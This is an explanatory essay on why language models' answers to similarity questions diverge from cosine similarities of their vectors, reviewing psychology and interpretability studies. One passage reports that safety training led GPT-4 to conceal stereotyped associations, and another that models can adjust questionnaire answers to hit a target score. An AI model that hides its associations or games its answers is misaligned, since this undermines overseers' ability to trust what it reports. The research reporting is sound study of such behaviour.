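A model asked which word is more similar to "cat" can answer "meow" while its vectors put "rat" closer, because the answer and the cosine come from different calculations on different input. Several causes could produce such gaps, each with a different pattern. For example, some gaps should shrink as models get larger, while others should appear only for certain kinds of word pair. No published study appears to have measured how much each cause contributes, but experiments on most of them show which are plausible.

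### Comparing two words together

When a model is asked how similar a cat and a rat are, it processes both words and the question together. To compute a cosine, researchers usually run each word through the model separately, so the vector for "cat" is the same whatever it is compared with. If people's sense of what "cat" means shifts with the comparison, a cosine between fixed vectors can't reflect that shift.

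Tversky (1977), in *Features of similarity*, questioned theories that treat similarity as distance in a space. He described each thing as a set of features instead. Similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with those that only one of them has. In this *contrast model*, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where A and B are the two sets of features, f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the features of the thing named first count more, so the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a.

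For example, suppose that North Korea and China share 6 equally important features, while North Korea has 4 of its own and China, the more prominent country, has 10. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 5 − 0.8 = 0.2. Tversky and his colleague Gati had two groups of people rate 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. A cosine is the same in both directions, so no choice of layer or centring could reproduce this asymmetry.

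Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, gave the country pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used three wordings and four temperatures, for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. Every model rated some pairs differently when the order of the countries was switched. The researchers counted a combination as human-like if its ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first, and if there was no significant difference when one prompt asked for both orders. They report nine such combinations, but their table lists eight.

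That is weak evidence of a human-like effect. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 tests, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.017. Three of the eight listed results also come from the wording "how similar are" the two countries, which doesn't specify a direction of comparison. Unlike cosine similarity, which is the same in either order, the models' answers changed with the order of the countries, but mostly not in the way people's answers do.

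Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, even when the model's knowledge of how two words relate is asymmetrical. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) uses BERT's predictions in thousands of contexts to estimate how probable each word in a pair is given the other. The resulting asymmetries correlated with those in people's word associations, while cosine represented BERT's word meanings poorly. Some of the gap between a model's answers and its cosine similarities may therefore come from the cosine formula rather than the vectors.

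Tversky also proposed that the other options affect how similar two things seem. People group the options by whichever features divide them well, and things in the same group then seem more alike. If someone is choosing the best match for "cat" from "dog", "lion" and "tiger", the division into pets and wild animals may favour "dog". With "wolf" in place of "tiger", the division into cats and dogs may favour "lion". A fixed cosine puts "dog" and "lion" in the same order in both cases.

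Whether people reliably show this effect is less certain. The entry *Features of similarity* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, and classes the outcome as mixed. They found an average effect of 4.75%, in line with Tversky's, but in another of their results the remaining effect was only 0.41% and not significant. It may therefore matter little that cosines don't take the other options into account.

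A comparison may need both concepts at once for another reason. According to *Splitting the Differences* (Markman and Gentner, 1993), people compare two concepts by lining up their structures. This separates differences that depend on something the concepts share, such as a car having four wheels and a motorcycle two, from features with no counterpart, such as a car's roof. A vector for "car" alone can't show which of a car's features have a counterpart, because that depends on the other word.

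If it matters that the model processes the words together, hidden states from a prompt that contains both words should match its answers better than hidden states from each word alone. Schiekiera and colleagues came close to testing this when they took vectors from a prompt with the forced-choice instructions, but they left out the candidate words, so the model still processed each noun without the others.

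### The question decides what counts

Cats and rats are both mammals with tails, but cats commonly hunt rats and not the other way round. How similar they are depends on which of these respects matters, and psychologists have long objected that similarity has no single value until someone specifies the relevant respects. A prompt can specify them, whereas an ordinary cosine uses the same dimensions with the same weights for every purpose. In the invented example, giving the second dimension four times the weight of the first put "meow" closer to "cat" than "rat" is. A question could have a similar effect inside a model.

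*A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) reports a large gap between the two measures when they are used to assess similarity in incidental content, such as a question's setting. When two questions in a large test share such content, people's results on them may be linked for reasons unrelated to ability. The study compared several similarity measures with the correlations between questions that remain after a statistical model has accounted for ability. A prompted model's similarity scores correlated with these remaining correlations at 0.50, and cosine similarities at only 0.06. The prompted model had the advantage of assessing the relevant kind of content, while the cosines reflected the whole text. If the cosines came from a different model, that could also explain part of the gap.

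Search is a similar case, because a passage can answer a query without resembling it. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) asked chat models to rate the relevance of passages from 0 to 3, then compared the resulting rankings with rankings by the similarity of vectors from text-embedding models. Although the chat models were asked about relevance directly, the best of them did only about as well as the embedding models.

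The human relevance ratings may partly explain the divergence. For a query about the definition of axon terminals, one passage described "small bulges at the end of the axon". The human rating was 0, while GPT-5.1 gave it a 3 after reasoning. Benescu and de Jong examined 94 passages that GPT-5.1 appeared to have rated too highly and judged the human rating wrong for 89 of them, though their count is not independent. If they are right, people who judge relevance by surface likeness produce ratings that favour cosines.

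### Answering is a skill of its own

The smallest chat models often answer badly even when their vectors are good, because answering takes more than knowing what the words mean. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) studied this problem by comparing models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to words and sentences. It did not compare the answers with cosines, so its results are only indirect evidence about similarity.

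For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and measure the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed the second task perfectly would assign the same probabilities in both cases.

Hu and Levy used four tasks, which move gradually away from ordinary prediction:

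| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles |
| Choose the more plausible last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | 395 pairs |
| Judge whether a single sentence is good English | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs, both sentences together |

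For each task, they compared the direct probabilities with results from three prompts. The simplest prompt put the sentence right before the model's response, and the most complex put more text in between. The six models were three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Models answered better when asked about two sentences together than about one. The correlation between prompted and direct measurements also tended to weaken as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt became less direct. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Rating similarity on a scale is also very different from predicting the next word, so we expect only a loose connection between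 a model's ratings and its internal representations.

These models are now old, and direct probabilities no longer have the advantage for large models. In Song and Mahowald's grammar experiment, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, but larger ones did better when prompted. The two methods still agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.25.

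For example, suppose that both methods are right on 90% of sentence pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 puts their agreement a quarter of the way from 82% to 100%, at 86.5%. The methods are equally accurate but make most of their errors on different pairs. Similarly, answers and cosines could match human judgments equally often but mostly fail on different pairs.

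Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, repeated the comparison with 17 current models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, which have 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He tested whether they understand stress. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". He used 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

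Comparing the sentences' probabilities gave results above chance for every model, while prompting worked poorly for small models and improved with size. For several of the larger Gemma 4 models, prompting the model to choose between the sentences gave much better results than comparing probabilities. The best result, 95.3%, came from prompting the 31-billion-parameter version this way. Yes/no questions about single sentences gave worse results than choices, as in the study by Hu and Levy.

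Pasternak suggests that chat models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which distorts the sentence probabilities but doesn't matter when a model only has to read the sentences. To test this, he marked the stress with random symbols that a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for the probabilities. Choices significantly beat probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. So a direct measurement can also underestimate what a model has learned. Cosines have different weaknesses, but a low cosine score, like a wrong answer, may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

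Larger models don't always give a usable answer either. In Benescu and de Jong's search experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to give a single number as its answer for 7,473 of 9,260 pairs of query and passage. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters failed 8,312 times, while one with 8 billion failed only 84 times. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the leading models at the time, so the problem was probably the answer format rather than an inability to judge relevance.

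### Similarity or relatedness

Human judgments, the model's prompted answers and vector similarities may also differ in how much they reflect similarity in kind and how much they reflect association. In the triplets that Linhardt and colleagues used, people matched "dryer" with "lint", while vector similarity paired it with "dishwasher". If this difference causes a gap between the two measures, the disagreement should be concentrated in pairs that are strongly associated but different in kind, and new instructions should change the model's answers but not the cosine similarities.

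Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, found that GPT-4 follows the distinction fairly well. When given nearly the same instructions as people, GPT-4 produced ratings that correlated with theirs at 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on SimVerb-3500, a similar set of 3,500 verb pairs. The best cosines in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reached 0.78 on SimLex-999, though they came from a different model.

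Explicit instructions reduced the influence of shared contexts on GPT-4's ratings but did not remove it. GPT-4 still rated opposite verbs as much more similar than people did, by 2.53 points on average, and its worst mismatches on SimLex-999 included "husband" and "wife" and "north" and "south". Shared contexts probably raise its ratings for opposites, as they raise cosines. GPT-4 also overestimated how related two uses of an ambiguous word are, as in "toast the strudel" and "toast the host".

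### Frequency and spelling

Word frequency, spelling and the offset that all vectors share can distort cosines, but frequency and spelling can also affect the model's answers. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that occurs less often in text. A model that rates similarity from 0 to 100 might likewise give common numbers more often, regardless of which words it is comparing.

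Shared digits also influenced the number ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, even in base 8. Such influences can explain a gap only if they are stronger in one measure than in the other. A researcher could check this by using word frequency and spelling to predict each similarity table, removing the predicted part and comparing what is left. If the answers and the cosines then agreed better, unequal distortions would explain some of the gap.

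### Has the model seen the human ratings?

SimLex-999 has been public since 2014, so a model may have seen its word pairs with people's ratings during training, which is called *contamination*. A memorised rating is tied to a pair of words, so it should improve the ratings a model gives when it sees both words much more than it improves the cosine between words processed separately. If contamination explains why the model's answers match people's ratings better than the cosines do, that advantage should shrink or disappear on new pairs.

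Models have memorized other published material from psychology. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. It reports that current models can accurately recall the questions, score the answers and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. These questionnaires probably appear in far more texts than a table of word ratings does, so the results show only that the concern is reasonable.

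Trott made the most direct check of whether GPT-4 copies human word ratings from its training data. He used ratings of iconicity, the extent to which a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "slurp". GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.63 with a set released after its training, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for two older sets it could have seen. If GPT-4 had been copying the older ratings, we would expect the opposite. Trott also applied a method for detecting memorised datasets and reports further evidence against contamination. However, the argument from release dates covers only iconicity, and GPT-4's highest correlation in the study was on SimLex-999, a set of similarity ratings.

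Copying memorised English ratings can't fully explain GPT-4's score on the Dutch word pairs in *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*. GPT-4 scored 0.761, while a model that had perfectly memorised the English ratings of the corresponding pairs and repeated them would have scored 0.73. The margin is small, and memorised ratings may have helped.

### Order, scale and chance

An answer also depends on details unrelated to the words' meanings, such as which option comes first. Song and Mahowald and Pasternak remove this order effect by asking each question in both orders and combining the probabilities. Let d be a model's preference for "meow" over "rat", and b its bias towards whichever option comes first, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's). If the bias adds to the preference, the log-odds of "meow" are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it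 comes second, so their average is d.

With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the log-odds are 2.5 and −1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18 for "meow". The model would usually name the first option in either order, so its printed answers would seem to show no preference, but the probabilities show a preference for "meow". Researchers can't always make this correction with closed models. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to the necessary probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models in 2023.

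Random variation between answers lowers correlations too. For example, a model's ratings might correlate with people's at 0.80 when averaged over a very large number of answers per pair. If single answers have a reliability of 0.5, one answer per pair would correlate at only 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.57. Averaging ten answers would raise the reliability to 0.91 and the correlation to 0.76. Cosines don't need averaging, because the same input normally gives the same vector.

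The variation may also be uneven. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 how probable an event was, its answers varied most for events of medium probability, as people's do. If the same is true of similarity ratings, they vary most for moderately similar pairs. Ties on a coarse scale add to the problem. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the random variation, but not the effects of option order or the coarse scale.

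### Which causes favour the answers?

The causes work in different directions, so they can partly cancel each other out. The table lists each cause's expected direction and a change that should reduce its effect.

| Cause | Measure that looks more human | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer draws on both words together | Answers | Taking vectors from a prompt with both words |
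| People and model receive the same instructions | Answers | Including the instructions when computing the vectors |
| The model has memorised human ratings | Answers | Testing new word pairs |
| Frequency, spelling or a shared offset distorts the cosines | Answers | Centring the vectors and controlling for frequency and spelling |
| The model has difficulty answering | Vectors | Using larger models or simpler questions |
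| Option order, coarse scales and chance distort the answers | Vectors | Balancing the order, using probabilities and averaging |
| People, prompt and vectors weigh similarity and relatedness differently | Either | Matching the prompt to the human instructions |

The vectors do better than the answers in small models, but the gap narrows as models grow. The best explanation is that small models have more difficulty answering. In the largest models, the answers could then do better than the vectors because they benefit from context and clear instructions. But larger models may also memorise more of their training text, so contamination could produce the same trend. Testing models on new word pairs would separate the two explanations, because a better ability to answer should still help with those pairs, while memorised ratings should not.

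## Which measure better reflects what the model represents?

Suppose someone asks a model whether an orange is more like a tennis ball or a watermelon. The model answers "tennis ball", which is about the same size, but its vector for "orange" has a higher cosine similarity with its vector for "watermelon", which is also a fruit. Which result better reflects how the model represents an orange depends partly on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

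In the weakest sense, a model represents whatever a researcher can decode from its activations. If a linear probe can recover objects' diameters from the model's hidden states, the model represents size in this sense. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) uses the word in roughly this way. It defines a feature's representation as the part of the model's activity that the feature's value predicts, whether or not that activity affects the output.

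A stricter sense of "represent" requires the model to use the information. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. A model would represent size in this sense if shifting the hidden state of "orange" towards those of larger objects made the model say that an orange won't fit in a cup.

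"Represents" can also mean that the model has a stable structure that it uses in many tasks. In that structure, an orange would be close to a watermelon whether the model was rating similarity, listing features or predicting which fruits share a property.

Agreement with people doesn't answer any of these questions. If people chose the watermelon, the cosines would match their choice, but the match wouldn't show which information produced it. The cosine might be higher for the watermelon because it is a fruit or because the two words occur together in recipes. The match also wouldn't show that the model uses this information, since it answered "tennis ball", or that its concepts keep the same arrangement in other tasks.

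### Judgments as evidence of hidden structure

Psychologists use similarity judgments to infer how people organise concepts, and some researchers do the same with models. Han and colleagues, for example, take a model's ratings as evidence of its internal representations, though they acknowledge that the ratings are not direct measures of them.

Studdiford and colleagues give two reasons for relying on models' choices instead of their activations. First, no general method exists for finding which parts of a model carry its knowledge of concepts, so it is hard to choose comparable activations from 77 different models. Second, giving people and models the same simple task makes the comparison "species-fair" (they cite Chaz Firestone's 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* for this idea). They argue that any remaining disagreement then reflects a real difference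 in representation, not in method.

That last claim is too strong, because the same question can test different things in people and in models. For example, some small models have trouble with the reply format, but people don't. The tasks in the study also differed, since the people saw photographs and picked the odd one out.

Defenders of judgments can reply that a poor answer is a reason to improve the question. Ku and colleagues recommend separating *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a system shows under particular conditions. Han and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4 that one kind of mammal had some property and asked how likely it was that all mammals had it. GPT-4's answers were uncorrelated with people's. But when the researchers put GPT-4's similarity ratings into the psychological formula they also used with GPT-3.5, the results matched people's judgments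 better. They suspect that training with human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to generalise from little evidence. The researchers had therefore found knowledge that GPT-4's direct answers didn't show, without access to its activations.

When two kinds of question give conflicting answers, it is less clear what to conclude. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, often matched Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. They conclude that the word task exposes associations that safety training has taught the model to conceal. But the matched words are outputs too, so they don't necessarily show what the model represents. Ku and colleagues also report that these associations affect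 the model's later decisions, which is better evidence that the model represents them.

Ku and colleagues also offer a way to see the two measures as complementary. They use three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the representations and procedures it uses, and the *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries them out. They list similarity judgments as a method for studying the algorithmic level and the analysis of activations as a method for studying the implementation level.

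The two measures could then accurately measure different things, but they can't be completely independent. If an orange is close to a tennis ball in the model's algorithm, something in the activations must make the model behave that way. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. A disagreement between the measures still needs an explanation.

### Same answers, different similarities

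The main argument for internal measurements is that a model can represent information and still answer questions about it incorrectly. Hu and Levy's comparison of prompts with direct probabilities supports this, as do the small models whose vectors matched people's choices even though their answers were no better than guesses.

The most serious objection is that similarities inside a network may have little to do with what the network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for a simple network with two layers of weights. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, a researcher can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is still the same, because

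W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

but the hidden vector is now Qh, so the similarities between hidden vectors can change. Doubling one dimension of the invented cat, rat and meow vectors, while halving the same dimension of the context vector, was a special case of this.

A network's hidden representations can change drastically without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues took a network that had to place items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made the hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The outputs stayed correct, but the similarity table no longer reflected the hierarchy. They did much the same with a small nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, making its hidden activity resemble a picture of two elephants without changing the labels it gave the training images.

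Conversely, a network can change its behaviour without changing its hidden vectors, because later layers can use the same vectors differently. Instruction tuning may have worked partly this way in Gemma2-2B, where the answers improved much more than the vectors.

Cosines can still be meaningful despite these results, because training may favour some arrangements over others. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, the need to tolerate small random changes in the weights determined the similarities, but the need to do well on new data or tolerate noise in the inputs did not.

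The reason is that errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden values are large, while errors in W₁ do more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. For a single dimension with a hidden value of a and an output weight of 1/a, the output is always 1, but the expected damage grows with

a² + 1/a².

This sum is 2 when a is 1 and 4.25 when a is 2 or ½, so the balanced version (a = 1) is the most robust. In the full network, the same pressure toward robustness determines the whole similarity table, although the vectors can still rotate together.

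Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods favouring small weights could have a similar effect. A language model's similarities may therefore be much less arbitrary than the proof allows. The study didn't include language models, so it doesn't show how much freedom their training leaves.

### Vectors can hide knowledge too

Even if training determines the similarities, they can reflect some of the features a network computes much more than others. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

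For example, suppose that centred vectors have a length of 1, that the easy feature accounts for 50% of each vector's squared length and the hard feature for 5%, and that the rest is unrelated between lists. Two lists that match on the easy feature but differ on the hard one then have an average cosine of about 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and if they match only on the hard feature, the average is about −0.45. The network's outputs are equally accurate for both features, but the cosine depends almost entirely on the easy one.

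Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using RSA, one that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. Using cosine similarity didn't solve the problem.

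Difficulty is only one source of this bias. Features that a network learns earlier, or that are more common in its training data, tend to take up more of the variance. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model outputs earlier do too. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more of the variance.

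If language models learn what kind of thing an orange is earlier or more easily than they learn its size, their cosines could mostly reflect kind even when the models can use size on request. The answer "tennis ball" would then reflect knowledge of size that the cosine didn't capture. This is only an analogy with much simpler networks, but it shows that either measure can fail to capture something a model has learned.

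A system can use information that no simple measure would find. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces the right result in encrypted form, but the numbers look meaningless without the key. The technique is too slow for many uses, and the paper suggests that such practical limits may push real networks towards simpler formats.

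The danger is in treating the strongest activation patterns as a complete account of what a network represents. The paper does not conclude that researchers should stop analysing activations. The easy feature does affect the network's behaviour, and two networks that both compute it do have something in common.

### Is there one structure to find?

People who favor either judgments or activations assume that a model has an underlying arrangement of concepts. Suresh and colleagues doubted this after GPT-3's similarities changed with the task. If they are right, the model has no context-free similarities for either measure to recover.

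People's judgments also depend on the task. The same person may match an orange with a tennis ball when judging size and with a watermelon when judging kind, without having learned anything in between. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* draws on a theory that explains this by separating *representation*, the knowledge a person has stored, from *control*, the process that selects the knowledge a task requires.

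A simple formula shows how stable knowledge can produce different similarities:

similarity = w × (likeness in kind) + (1 − w) × (likeness in size).

Suppose the watermelon scores 1 for likeness in kind to the orange and 0.2 for likeness in size, while the tennis ball scores 0 and 0.9. If the task sets w at 0.8, the similarities are 0.84 for the watermelon and 0.18 for the tennis ball. If it sets w at 0.2, they are 0.36 and 0.72, so the choice changes from the watermelon to the tennis ball even though the four scores stay the same.

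A sceptic can accept this and still deny that any one table of similarities is the right one. In the example, the scores stay the same, and each task produces its own table from them. The disagreement can therefore be tested by checking whether a few fixed scores and a weight for each task can reproduce all of a model's similarity tables. If they can, the model has a stable structure. If every new task needs new scores, the sceptic has a much stronger case.

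### Steering judgments by kind or by size

Researchers can test what information a model uses by changing its activations and seeing whether its answers change. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* compares such interventions with ordinary prompts. It uses 46 roughly round objects, of which 25 are artefacts and 21 are fruits or vegetables. Sizes are balanced across the two groups, so an object's size doesn't indicate its kind. People had judged triplets of these objects either by size or by kind.

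The researchers tried to make three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-14B, do the same. They used instructions such as "most similar to the first item in terms of SIZE", with or without solved examples, and three ways of changing the hidden states:

- A *task vector* is the hidden state at the end of a prompt that contains solved triplets. The researchers inserted it into a prompt without any.
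- *DiffMean* takes the hidden state after examples judged by size, subtracts the one after examples judged by kind, and adds the difference to the hidden state for a new triplet. To steer towards kind, the subtraction goes the other way.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found the feature that was most active for each type of judgment and added a large amount of it. They could do this only with Gemma-2-9B, and only at one layer.

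They collected about 2,500 choices for each method, fitted a two-dimensional behavioural embedding to them and compared it with the human spaces. The table gives the Procrustes correlations for a neutral question, which didn't mention size or kind, and for explicit instructions without examples.

| Model | Human kind space, neutral question | Human kind space, asked about kind | Human size space, neutral question | Human size space, asked about size |
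|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

All three models already judged mostly by kind when asked the neutral question, so asking about kind made little difference except in the largest model. Asking about size moved only Gemma-2-27B closer to the human size space and moved Qwen much further away. As with the tools and reptiles, part of the high agreement on kind may come simply from separating the two groups.

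Prompts produced more correct choices than the interventions did, for both kind and size. Models steered towards kind by the interventions also agreed less with people. Their correlations with the human kind space ranged from 0.26 to 0.66, and every reported correlation was lower than the same model's when asked the neutral question without intervention. For size, only the sparse autoencoder produced a significant match, and its correlation of 0.56 was hardly different from Gemma-2-9B's when asked the neutral question.

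The study is good evidence that instructions are the better way to make these models judge by a chosen property, but much weaker evidence about the geometry inside them. The paper calls its fitted spaces representations, but it derives them from the models' choices and doesn't compare them with similarities between hidden states. Asking about size might move the vectors for "orange" and "tennis ball" closer together, or leave them in place and change how later layers compare them, and either would produce the same choices.

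The failed interventions are also weak evidence that the models lack a usable representation of size. Each changed the hidden state at only one token and one layer. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts for these tests consisted of object names joined by plus signs and "OR", without the written instruction in the neutral question. The models may have processed these prompts less accurately, which would lower their scores regardless of the intervention's effect.

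Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change in a model using the same tools that are biased toward finding the strongest patterns, so even successful interventions may leave weaker patterns untested. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer, so it can show that the model is able to use a piece of information, but not that the model uses only that information.

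### What a model can put into words

Another possibility is that a model's answers depend on only part of what its activations contain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic make a related argument in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They compare language models with the brain as described by *global workspace* theory, in which a small part of the brain's processing becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most remains automatic.

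MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". It does so by measuring the activations' average causal effect on the model's later outputs across many contexts. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that the reportable part of a model's activations lies in a band of intermediate layers.

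If this is right, an ordinary cosine combines information the model can report with information it can't. Answers to similarity questions should depend mainly on the reportable part, so cosines from that part alone should match the answers better than cosines from the whole vector. This prediction is not one of the paper's established results. A model can also be ready to output "fruit" without using that concept to compare an orange with a watermelon.

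Even if the prediction succeeded, the model's answers wouldn't be the better measure for every purpose. They might be the best guide to what the model can reason about explicitly but still miss information that affects its behaviour automatically.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would compare both measures with a behaviour that is neither a similarity judgment nor a cosine. A good candidate is the task that Han and colleagues used, inferring from one item's property whether another item shares it. For one known item p, a target c and a category with n members, their formula gives the strength of the inference as

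α × sim(p, c) + (1 − α) × (1/n) × Σ sim(p, cᵢ),

where α is between 0 and 1 and the sum covers every member of the category. The second part doesn't depend on the target. If the known item is always an orange, the formula therefore predicts a stronger inference for whichever fruit is more similar to it.

Researchers could take an open model and find triplets on which the two measures disagree. For example, the model might rate "peach" as more similar to "orange" than "lime" is, while the cosine similarity with "orange" is higher for "lime". They would then tell the model that oranges have a made-up property and ask how likely it is that peaches and limes have it too. The ratings predict a higher probability for peaches, while the cosines predict a higher one for limes. With 400 independent triplets, the standard error around a chance score of 50% would be 2.5 percentage points, so even a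 55% success rate for one measure would be informative.

The triplets should be new, with the usual precautions about layer, wording and option order. This version still gives the ratings an advantage, because the inference is also an answer to a prompt. To reduce that advantage, researchers could train a copy of the model on sentences stating that oranges contain an invented substance, then measure how much more probable the same statement becomes for peaches and for limes. The model would not have to follow an instruction or use a scale. Another model's ratings and cosines should serve as a control for knowledge that language models share.

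To test whether the model uses the similarities, the researchers could shift the hidden state of "orange" slightly towards "lime" and see whether the model becomes more likely to attribute the property to limes. As in Cacioli's test with numbers, they would need to try several layers and include random shifts for comparison. If the cosines predicted the inferences and these shifts changed them, the vectors would reflect information that the model uses but that is absent from the ratings. If the ratings predicted the inferences and the shifts had no more effect than the random ones, the cosines would probably measure something that matters little for this behaviour.

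Finally, the experiment should include properties that depend on different kinds of likeness, such as containing an enzyme and fitting into a particular box. If one measure predicted the inferences for all of them, that would be good evidence that it captures a stable structure. If the cosines did better for enzymes and the ratings did better for boxes, neither would be a general measure of similarity in the model, and researchers would have to choose between them based on which behaviour they wanted to explain.
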